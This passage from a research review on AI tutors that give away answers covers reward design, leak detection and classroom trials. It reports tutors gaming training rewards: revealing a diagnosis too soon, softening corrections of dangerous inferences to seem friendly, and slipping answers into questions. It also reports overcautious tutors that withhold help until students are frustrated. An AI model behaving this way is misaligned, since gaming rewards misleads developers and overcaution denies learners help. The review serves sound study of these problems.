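Macina and colleagues responded with several rules. The correctness gate rejects a tutor that asks the student to repeat supplied material or never engages with the problem. The length penalty gives long messages more weight, so a tutor can't dilute a lecture with short filler messages. During development, they also read conversations and had a separate judge score how much of the work the student did independently. These precautions are sensible, but there are no published counts of how often each trick occurred before or after the rules were introduced.

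*ClinTutor-R1* (2025) describes a similar shortcut in a tutor that leads a group of students towards a medical diagnosis. In early experiments, when the reward emphasised whether the group reached the correct diagnosis, the tutor learned to reveal it too soon. When rewarded for friendliness, the tutor sometimes softened or withheld its corrections of dangerous inferences. The final reward combined scores for teaching and structure with a veto for unsafe advice. The share of vetoed responses fell from 8–12% early in training to under 2%, but this measures clinical safety and doesn't show how often the tutor still revealed the diagnosis.

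*Fragments posed as questions* are closer to partial leaks. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues report that tutors trained with a low penalty asked questions such as "2+3=?" even when instructed not to give away the answer. If the student's task was to work out which numbers to add, this question reveals them. The division question about the shirt is the same kind of fragment, with slightly harder arithmetic. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues treat fragments as a shortcut, but their judge's written rules do not mention them.

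These cases are hard even for people, as the calculator conversation in the same paper shows. The tutor, trained with λ = 0.75, was the first to call 81 the answer, although the right answer was 6561. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues still caption the conversation as a good example in which the "teacher guides the student without directly giving the answer".

The 2025 reward would probably give this conversation a low score because 81 is wrong, not because the tutor disclosed it. If the student repeated 81 in all eight test answers, the solve rate would be zero, and the reward would also be zero if the judges accepted the conversation. If a tutor plainly dictated 6561 and the student always copied it, the reward would be 1 − 0.75 = 0.25 even if the judges rejected the conversation. If the tutor in this conversation had dictated 6561 in the same disguised way and the judges hadn't noticed, the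 reward would have been the full 1.

Of the two gates of 2026, the no-handover judge might miss the problem, because the tutor never states 6561 and the student had already noticed that the original number was a perfect square. The correctness gate should still reject the conversation, both for the false answer and for asking the student to repeat it. This depends on the judge checking the mathematics, which is easier because it receives the correct answer.

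### Disclosures that add up

A tutor can also give away a solution in pieces. Over several messages, it might say that 80% of the price is left, that 80% is 0.8, that the original price times 0.8 gives the sale price, and that division undoes multiplication. Each of these could be a reasonable reply to a confused student, but if the student contributed nothing in between, the tutor has supplied the whole solution.

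One reason to judge whole transcripts is that a judge that reads the complete conversation can, in principle, combine pieces of an answer given in separate messages. Kadir's screening system, which read each message together with the conversation so far, reduced the leaks that a panel of judges found from 22 to 2 in 320 conversations built around a single request. In 160 longer conversations, where the student adapted its requests over several messages, leaks fell only from 20 to 6, so disclosures spread over several messages seem harder to stop. The true numbers are probably higher, because the panel missed most of the leaks that people found.

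A judge that sees only one conversation cannot add up what a tutor discloses across several. In *Leaks by Installments*, Muttineni, Narayan and David (2026) studied students who collect a solution over separate sessions, or who ask for a worked solution to the same problem with different numbers. They propose a *disclosure ledger*, a record of what the tutor has already shown each student. Before sending a reply, the software checks what the student could work out after reading it, not just what the reply states.

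To do this, the software breaks the solution into steps. It counts a step as derivable if the tutor has disclosed its result, or if the tutor has demonstrated the method and the student already has, or can derive, the numbers it needs. It withholds a reply that would make the final answer derivable or would make more than a set share of the steps derivable. That share is half in most of the tests, and it is calculated without the steps that the student has already completed correctly.

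To solve the shirt problem, the student subtracts to find that 0.8 of the price is left, then divides 80 by 0.8. If the tutor discloses 0.8, one of the two steps is derivable, which is just within the limit. If the student asks for a full solution to the jacket problem in a later session, that solution would demonstrate both subtraction and division, so the student could derive the price of the shirt. The ledger would block that solution, even though it contains neither 0.8 nor 100.

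Muttineni and colleagues tested the ledger with two small language models as tutors, 60 word problems for each, and scripted students. The table shows how often the student ended up with the final answer:

| Way of getting the answer | Tutor | No check | Check within each session | Ledger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked solution with different numbers | Qwen2.5-3B | 58% | 58% | 8% |
| Worked solution with different numbers | Phi-3.5-mini | 100% | 100% | 18% |
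| One step per session | Qwen2.5-3B | 43% | 6% | 6% |
| One step per session | Phi-3.5-mini | 100% | 7% | 7% |

The ledger made a large difference to worked solutions but none to requests for one step at a time. These problems had only four steps, so a check within each session already stopped most of those requests. In the tests with real models, scripted students who were not trying to extract the answer still finished 98% of the problems. In a simulation with longer problems and up to twelve sessions, the ledger reduced step-by-step leaks from 33.8% to 24.6%. Halving the share of steps that the tutor could disclose reduced them further, to 13.6%, but weaker students then finished 85.9% of problems instead of 94.0%.

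A training penalty misses leaks between sessions because the reward covers only one conversation. Unless training spans several conversations, developers would need to keep a record like the ledger while the tutor is in use.

It is also unclear whether the ledger should count a worked example as a leak. Teachers have always used worked examples, and the 2026 rule explicitly allows a tutor to demonstrate a method on a different example. If a student uses a worked jacket problem to solve the shirt problem, the ledger counts a leak, but the 2026 test counts the same kind of transfer, from the shirt to the jacket, as learning. The ledger treats any method a student has seen as one the student can use, so it can't distinguish copying the steps from understanding them.

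### Measuring how much a hint gives away

A yes-or-no verdict treats a slightly generous hint like a complete solution, or like no leak at all. A graded measure could instead record how much a hint raises the student's chance of solving the problem:

gain = chance of a right answer with the hint − chance without it

This has some appeal as a reward term because a program can estimate both chances by sampling answers from a simulated student. The division question would score high even though it never mentions 100.

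Good teaching also raises the chance of a right answer. Imagine a student who understands percentages but has carelessly taken 20% of 80. The hint "20% of what?" might raise this student's chance from 0.1 to 0.9. For a student who is weak at decimals, the hint "What is 80 divided by 0.8?" might raise it only from 0.1 to 0.7. These figures are invented but plausible. The first hint is better and has the larger gain, so a penalty on gain would punish the tutor for finding what the student had missed.

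The gain that Jangra and Muresan measured for hints on science questions is a version of this, based on how much of the correct answer a language model's reply contained. Across the 18 models that wrote the hints, the gain correlated at more than 0.7 with leakage, so it looks useful as a warning sign of leakage. But when 41 people used the hints, the gain correlated slightly negatively with whether they had learned something new from a hint (−0.12 or −0.14, depending on the version).

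Their ordinary leak detectors also agreed poorly with the participants' own reports. An exact search for the answer was correct for 83% of the hints it flagged, but it found only 7.5% of the leaks that participants reported. An LLM judge found 18%, but participants reported leaks in only 27% of the hints it flagged. The search missed "It is the first element on the periodic table", a hint for hydrogen. The judge flagged hints for aluminium that mentioned bauxite, its main ore, although the participant had not reported a leak.

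These two hints suggest why a fixed scale is difficult to build. A mention of bauxite gives the answer away to someone who knows what bauxite is and reveals almost nothing to anyone else, so the same hint can have a large gain for one student and none for another. The gain measured on a simulated student may not carry over to a child with different knowledge.

*Simulating Student-Tutor Interactions with LLMs for Multilingual Math Feedback* (2025) checked hints written by language models for the exact final answer. The highest rates were about 8% for a smaller Llama model and 2% for a larger one. Among hints that helped the simulated student correct itself, the share containing the answer was close to zero in most languages, though above 2% in Thai and Swahili. This is good evidence that a hint can raise a student's chance of success without containing the answer. It is weak evidence about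 partial leaks, because the check would always pass a hint like "What is 80 divided by 0.8?"

One possible refinement is to measure the student's gain on both the original problem and a new one that needs the same method. If the tutor just says 100, the student should do much better on the shirt problem but no better on the jacket problem. If the tutor teaches the idea, the student should improve on both. But the division question could also improve results on both, since the student can copy the pattern.

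The comparison also depends on what the student can see. In the 2026 tests, which hid the tutor's messages from the student, the general-purpose models that leaked least produced about twice as much gain on the original problem as on the new one, while those that leaked most produced similar gains on both. A large difference between the gains was therefore a sign of less leaking.

A more direct approach is for a judge to list the decisions needed to solve the problem and record whether the tutor or the student made each one first. If the tutor asks "20% of what?", the student still has to find the share that is left and decide to divide. A tutor that asks "What is 80 divided by 0.8?" has made both decisions, regardless of how the question affects the student's chance of success. The list would have to allow for other methods, such as seeing that 80 is four fifths of the price, so one fifth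 is 20 and the whole is 100. The judge would also need to record whether the student had already tried and failed, since a tutor may reasonably make one decision for a student who is stuck.

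## Do students learn more when the tutor discloses less?

A record of who made each decision would show only how much a tutor gives away. Testing whether students learn more when the tutor gives away less takes experiments with people, and there are few. Only ten of the 88 studies that Adak and colleagues examined measured how much people learned, and one of those tested whether the learning lasted or carried over to other material.

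### A field experiment with GPT-4

The best-known experiment, reported in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), took place at a large Turkish high school in the autumn of 2023. The researchers divided about fifty mathematics classes, with nearly 1,000 students, into three groups. The school had assigned students to these classes at random, except for honours classes, which the main analysis excludes, so the groups should have been similar at the start.

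Each class had four 90-minute sessions. The teacher reviewed a topic, the students worked on practice problems, and then they took an exam without books or laptops. Only the practice differed:

- The control group had the textbook and course notes.
- The *GPT Base* group also had a chat window with GPT-4, whose prompt contained the current problem and an instruction to help the student solve it.
- The *GPT Tutor* group had the same chat window, but the prompt told GPT-4 never to give the full solution, to ask for the student's own work first, and to start with as little information as possible.

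Each exam problem used much the same concepts as one of the practice problems. The exam was therefore a near-transfer test with the tutor gone, similar to the one that later supplied EDUARDO's reward, but with real students. The scores below are out of 100 and allow for differences in earlier grades:

| Group | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
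| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

Students with GPT Base scored 48% higher than the control group in practice and 17% lower in the exam. Those with GPT Tutor more than doubled the control group's practice score, but did about as well as the control group in the exam. The margin of error on the GPT Tutor exam comparison is about 2.5 points, so a large benefit and a large harm are both unlikely. Giving hints instead of answers seems to have prevented the harm to exam scores, but it didn't help students do better in the exam than they would have with a textbook.

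Students who used GPT Base did not realise they had learned less, and those who used GPT Tutor wrongly thought they had done significantly better in the exam.

The practice scores also show that testing students on the tutored problem while help is still available can overstate how much they learned. GPT Tutor raised scores by 36 points under those conditions, but produced no gain on similar problems without help.

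### Withholding or better hints?

The two tutors differed in more than disclosure. GPT Tutor's prompt also contained correct solutions and a list of common mistakes, which teachers at the school had written for each problem. For a question about parallel lines, the teachers suggested asking a student who hadn't started what they knew about the slopes of such lines. GPT Base had no such notes, and when Bastani and colleagues asked it for the answer to each of the 57 practice problems ten times, it was right only 51% of the time. The five-point gap between the two groups in the exam could therefore come from withholding answers, from correct mathematics or from better hints.

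Bastani and colleagues think the main cause was students using GPT Base as a crutch. The most common message to it was a request for the answer. Students also did worse on practice problems where GPT Base made more logical errors, but not measurably worse on the matching exam problems. If the errors had misled them, they should have done worse on the exam problems too.

By their own estimates, GPT Base's errors could account for more of the harm than this suggests. On problems that GPT Base always solved correctly, the estimated harm in the exam was 3.5 points, which is within the margin of error of zero. At GPT Base's average error rates, the estimated harm was about 5.5 points, so wrong answers would account for roughly two points. Each of these figures is imprecise, and copying may still explain most of the harm. But the analysis does not separate the effect of withholding answers from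 that of the teachers' notes. Separating them would require a fourth group, with a tutor that had the notes and gave answers freely.

GPT Tutor was also only moderately strict. Its prompt allowed it to include the next step beyond the student's work in a hint, and to give more information if the student still struggled. The experiment is therefore evidence for moderate withholding, but it provides little evidence about a tutor that must never name a method.

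More recent experiments also found harm from unrestricted help. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), one group working on fraction problems could ask ChatGPT for hints, answers or solutions, while the other had a panel of tips. According to the summary in *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), AI help improved performance in mathematics and reading across three experiments, but people then persisted less and did worse without it. These experiments compared free access to AI with no access, so they did not test a tutor that discloses less.

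### Telling or asking after a mistake

The closest test of withholding itself dates from November 2026. Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026), in *Turning Errors into Successes*, recruited 400 American adults who had failed a screening question about fencing a field beside a river. The participants then practised writing equations for three other fences. One had a 10-foot gate that needed no fencing, so the answer was 2x + 2y − 10 = 500. After each attempt, participants received one of four kinds of feedback:

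| Group | Feedback after each attempt |
|---|---|
| Correct answer | The right equation |
| Generic explanation | The right equation, a prewritten explanation and a diagram |
| Personalised explanation | The same, with two or three sentences from a language model about any error |
| Socratic tutoring | A chat with a language model that withheld the answer and asked guiding questions |

The Socratic tutor's prompt contained the same prewritten explanation that two of the other groups read. This largely avoids the problem with the Turkish experiment, where only one tutor had good material.

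On test questions aligned with the practice problems, the Socratic group scored 0.24 standard deviations higher than the groups that read explanations, enough to move an average participant from the 50th percentile to about the 59th. Participants in the Socratic group resolved 64% of their errors through the dialogue, and they found the session more interesting and less frustrating than the others did. Participants who read either kind of explanation did not reliably outscore those who saw only the answer. Before the experiment, Asher and colleagues predicted that Socratic tutoring would be no better than explanations, which makes the result more convincing.

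The Socratic group also took nearly twice as long, so some of its advantage may come from extra practice. A fairer comparison would have given the other groups more problems to fill the same time. The experiment is still good evidence that asking questions after a mistake can work better than telling, at least for adults in a single short session. But everyone attempted each problem before getting feedback, so it doesn't measure how much students lose when a tutor tells them the answer before they have tried.

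### LearnLM in British classrooms

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a trial of LearnLM, the Google tutoring model that had very low leak rates in simulated tests. Google's LearnLM team and Eedi, a mathematics platform, ran the trial in 2025 with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five British schools. Some pupils who got the first question of a unit wrong received a prewritten hint about the misconception behind their answer. Others chatted with a tutor, and the platform chose at random for each session whether the tutor was a human or LearnLM. The researchers told LearnLM to guide pupils with questions and not to reveal the answer. A human tutor approved, edited or replaced each of its messages before the pupil saw it.

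| Outcome | Prewritten hint | Human tutor | Supervised LearnLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on a second try at the same question | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Right on any later question in the unit | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| Right on the first question of the next unit | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

LearnLM's advantage over the prewritten hint was about 28 points on the same question but only 10 on the next topic. Here too, success on the tutored question greatly overstates what pupils could do afterwards. LearnLM led human tutors by 5.5 points on the next topic, but this lead is uncertain (95% interval −1.4 to +12.4).

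No group in this trial had a tutor that gave answers freely, so the results can't show that withholding caused the gains. They do show that a tutor told to withhold answers can help pupils about as much as a qualified teacher can, provided a teacher can overrule it. Eedi and Google DeepMind have since begun a larger trial, which Eedi's *Launched* describes as having four groups and 1,525 pupils in ten schools over twelve weeks.

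Other trials have found gains from AI tutoring that have little to do with how much the tutor discloses. In ten Taipei high schools, students on a five-month Python course all had the same AI tutor, but an algorithm chose the difficulty of the next problem for only half the groups. Students in those groups scored 0.15 standard deviations higher in the exam, according to the Mack Institute's *Research Spotlight*. Pardos and Bhandari (2024), in *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, found that students learned more algebra and statistics with ChatGPT's written help than with no help. If students learn more from a new tutor that discloses less than the old one, the reason may be that it chooses better problems or explains more clearly.

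### The case for telling students more

The argument against withholding too much is strongest for beginners. Someone who has never written an equation for a fence has little to draw on when a tutor asks for the first step. Asher and colleagues warn that a tutor that misjudges its questions may replace one question a student can't answer with several. Beginners often learn more from studying worked examples, where they don't have to search for the steps, than from struggling with unsolved problems, though this advantage tends to fade as they become more skilled.

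The experiments with language models don't clearly support the argument for worked examples. Asher and colleagues' participants were beginners at the task, yet explanations did not reliably help them more than the bare answer. *Guardrails or Roadblocks?* (Eastwood, Denny and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Tran et al. which even found that slower, Socratic tutoring in programming helped students with less prior knowledge most. But Asher and colleagues gave explanations only after an attempt, and the argument is strongest for examples given before a student's first attempt.

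A student who has been stuck for a long time may need to be told something, whatever their level. The tutors who supervised LearnLM evidently thought so. They edited or rewrote 926 of its 3,617 messages, and 44% of those changes (about one message in nine overall) adjusted the pace to avoid frustrating the pupil. One tutor recalled that pupils "just got frustrated" and lost interest in the question, so the tutor had to step in. Some pupils had already found the answer and wanted to move on, but LearnLM kept prompting them to explain it.

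A tutor working alone would have to recognise these moments itself. *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026) mentions no earlier study of whether a tutor that limits its help gives more as a student stays stuck. A rule against ever revealing the answer prevents the tutor from deciding to reveal it when a student stays stuck, which is one reason to prefer rules that take account of the student's attempts.

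Students can also go elsewhere for help. Eastwood and colleagues had 132 students on an introductory Python course solve three programming tasks with one of four versions of a GPT-4o assistant. None of the versions was supposed to give complete solutions. Two gave brief, direct help and two only asked questions. In each pair, one version could see the task and the student's code.

| Assistant | Helped me complete the tasks (1–5) | Messages per task | Used another chatbot |
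|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, sees the code | 4.27 | 4.1 | 9–15% |
| Direct, doesn't see the code | 4.16 | 4.7 | 9–15% |
| Socratic, sees the code | 3.53 | 5.1 | 23% |
| Socratic, doesn't see the code | 4.12 | 11.1 | 9–15% |

Students rated the Socratic assistant that could see their code significantly lower than the others. One called it "super rigid". Perhaps students find questions more irritating when the assistant can plainly see their code. Students in that group also used another chatbot most often (though only seven of the 30 did) and gave the fewest explanations that showed full understanding, but chance could easily explain both differences.

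The study may understate how many students would leave, because Eastwood and colleagues excluded those who never used the assistant. Low ratings don't prove that students learned less. The Turkish students were poor judges of their own learning, and people may dislike a tutor because it makes them work. But a student who switches to an unrestricted chatbot gets no benefit from the first tutor withholding answers.

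### What a very low leak rate costs

Kadir tried a strict filter on the same 599 replies that the rule-based checker had screened. It eliminated all 181 leaks that a majority of the judges had found, but it replaced 581 replies with stock messages, and the judges' helpfulness score fell by 0.62 points. A prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash tutor without a filter leaked in only 19 of 599 cases and scored 1.90 for helpfulness on the same scale. The comparison isn't exact because the models were different, but it suggests that much of the loss of helpfulness was avoidable. No students took part, and a stock message that seems unhelpful to a language model might still get a student to think.

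LearnLM may be another case of too much restraint. With a simulated student, it had leak rates of 0.9% to 2.6% but raised the solve rate by only 1.5 to 4.3 points, against 33 for GPT-4o. Copying could explain most of that gap. GPT-4o leaked in 35% of conversations, and the student fails about 75% of the problems without help. If the leaks fell on problems of average difficulty and the student copied every leaked answer, copying would account for 0.35 × 75, or about 26 points, of GPT-4o's gain. LearnLM's gains are still small for a tutor that rarely leaks, since the tutor trained with λ = 1.5 also leaked rarely and raised the solve rate by 21 points.

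LearnLM looked much better in the classroom trial. The trial used a version built on Gemini 2.0 Flash, probably closely related to the LearnLM 2.0 Flash in the simulated test, and 93% of pupils were right on their second try. The two tests differed in many ways. In the classroom, pupils chose from four options, the prompt identified the misconception behind each wrong answer, and teachers could rewrite the tutor's messages. Even so, LearnLM barely helped a simulated student but was part of a system that worked well with children, which is a good reason not to judge a tutor's restraint by simulated gains alone.

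### How students use tutors that ask questions

Most tests of tutors assume that a student will answer the tutor's questions. Neagu, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors*, checked this assumption in more than 9,000 conversations. They had GPT-5-mini score how much scaffolding the tutor gave and how far the student went along with it. The second score, *student uptake*, runs from −1, when the student sets the agenda, to +1, when the student follows the tutor's lead. The table shows the range of average scores across the datasets in each category:

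| Source of the conversations | Tutor's scaffolding (1–5) | Student uptake (−1 to +1) |
|---|---|---|
| Four benchmark datasets | 3.0 to 4.0 | 0.59 to 0.80 |
| Three deployed chatbots told to scaffold | 2.4 to 4.1 | 0.30 to 0.68 |
| Two deployed chatbots with no such instruction | 1.4 to 1.7 | −0.07 to −0.02 |

Among the deployed chatbots, the highest scores for both scaffolding and uptake came from a dataset that its creators had filtered to show effective use. In the other two datasets from chatbots told to scaffold, uptake averaged 0.30 and 0.36, about half the level in the benchmarks. Real students ignored questions, changed the subject or asked more directly for the answer. In one conversation on a university self-study platform, the chatbot kept guiding the student until the student demanded the answer, then gave it.

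These datasets differ in subject, age group and who opens the conversation, so the gap doesn't come only from the difference between tests and real use. Two human raters agreed with about 79% of the uptake scores, which is adequate for a gap this large. Neagu and colleagues argue that ignoring a tutor's question isn't always bad for learning, because a student may know exactly what they need or may have already spent hours on the problem. The study didn't measure learning, so its data can't show how often either was true.

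Other evidence from real use is consistent with this. According to Kadir, Kobler et al. (2026) found that students in deployed courses extracted answers from tutors. Tutors leak more answers when students press for them than when students cooperate. *Methodologies for Improving the Quality of AI Tutoring in K-12 Education* (2026) describes a school platform where students quickly found new ways to coax out answers after each change, and the platform lost some of its improvement.

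Many other students hardly use the tutor at all. Asher and colleagues describe Oreopoulos and Low's two-year randomised trial of Khanmigo, Khan Academy's tutor, in 18 middle schools. The median student used it in only 17% of the sessions in which they made mistakes, and only 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Test scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year, about the same gain as from similar use of Khan Academy's exercises without generative AI. The timing of a tutor's help may matter as much as what the tutor withholds. Tutors often wait for students to ask for help, whereas the Socratic tutor in Asher and colleagues' experiment started a conversation after every attempt.

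### Do simulated students learn as people do?

A reward based on a simulated student is useful only if that student responds to teaching roughly as a person would. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (Do, Sonkar and Sachan, 2026) tested this by having language models play a student with a wrong answer. Suppose the student adds ½ and ¼ by adding the numerators and adding the denominators, and gets 2/6. A teacher could point out the need for a common denominator, give advice about a different misconception, or only say that the answer is wrong. A student who held the misconception should benefit most from the first reply.

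The simulated students corrected themselves almost as often after the other two. These are the shares that switched to the right answer on a set of arithmetic problems:

| Simulated student | Relevant advice | Advice about another misconception | Only told it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73% | 68% | 59% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 91% | 89% | 73% |
| Qwen3-4B | 94% | 93% | 92% |

Do and colleagues summarise this as the success rate after relevant advice minus the average of the other two. A student who responded only to relevant advice would score 1, and one who ignored the content of the advice would score 0. Llama-3.1-8B scored about 0.09 and Qwen3-4B about 0.01. Real students wouldn't score 1 either, because they can often fix a careless slip after hearing only that it is wrong. But the models seem to drop the misconception they are supposed to have and solve the problem from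 scratch whenever anyone objects.

Llama-3.1-8B plays the student in much of the research on leak penalties. If it improves after almost any objection, a tutor that misses the student's misconception earns nearly as much reward as one that finds it. This may be one reason the tutors trained with a leak penalty in 2025 became no better at finding students' errors.

The problem is probably smaller in those training runs than in Do and colleagues' test, because the student in those runs makes its own mistakes on problems it often gets wrong, so it can't always produce the right answer just because someone objects. Its mistakes are genuine, but they needn't resemble a child's. Scarlatos et al. (2026), as summarised by Adak and colleagues, compared simulated students with real learners and found differences in what they say, the errors they make and how they learn.

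Simulated students also make the main drawbacks of withholding answers hard to see. Most of them never lose patience and leave, so training can teach a tutor to keep withholding answers for longer than real students would tolerate.

Training simulators on records of real students should help. Each simulator in *StudentSim* imitates one of 60 real people learning chess, English or mathematics. In chess, the simulators predicted a player's actual move 51% of the time, compared with 23% for GPT-5.4 told to play the student. They also scored 0.91 for responding to a tutor's guidance, compared with 0.72 for GPT-5.4. However, the second score measures how often the simulator reaches the *correct* answer after guidance, regardless of what the real student did next. A simulator that always accepted the tutor's guidance would score very well, though Do and colleagues would count this as a failure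 if the guidance was irrelevant.

Do and colleagues trained simulators to be more selective by showing them examples of students who changed their minds only after relevant advice. This raised the simulators' score by up to 0.56, so the fault seems correctable. It is not yet known whether a tutor trained with such a simulator would teach people better. The nearest evidence comes from *StudentSim*, in which expert players preferred a chess tutor trained with a simulator built from real records to one trained with GPT-5.4 as the student. But the players rated the tutor's advice rather than how much anyone learned from it.
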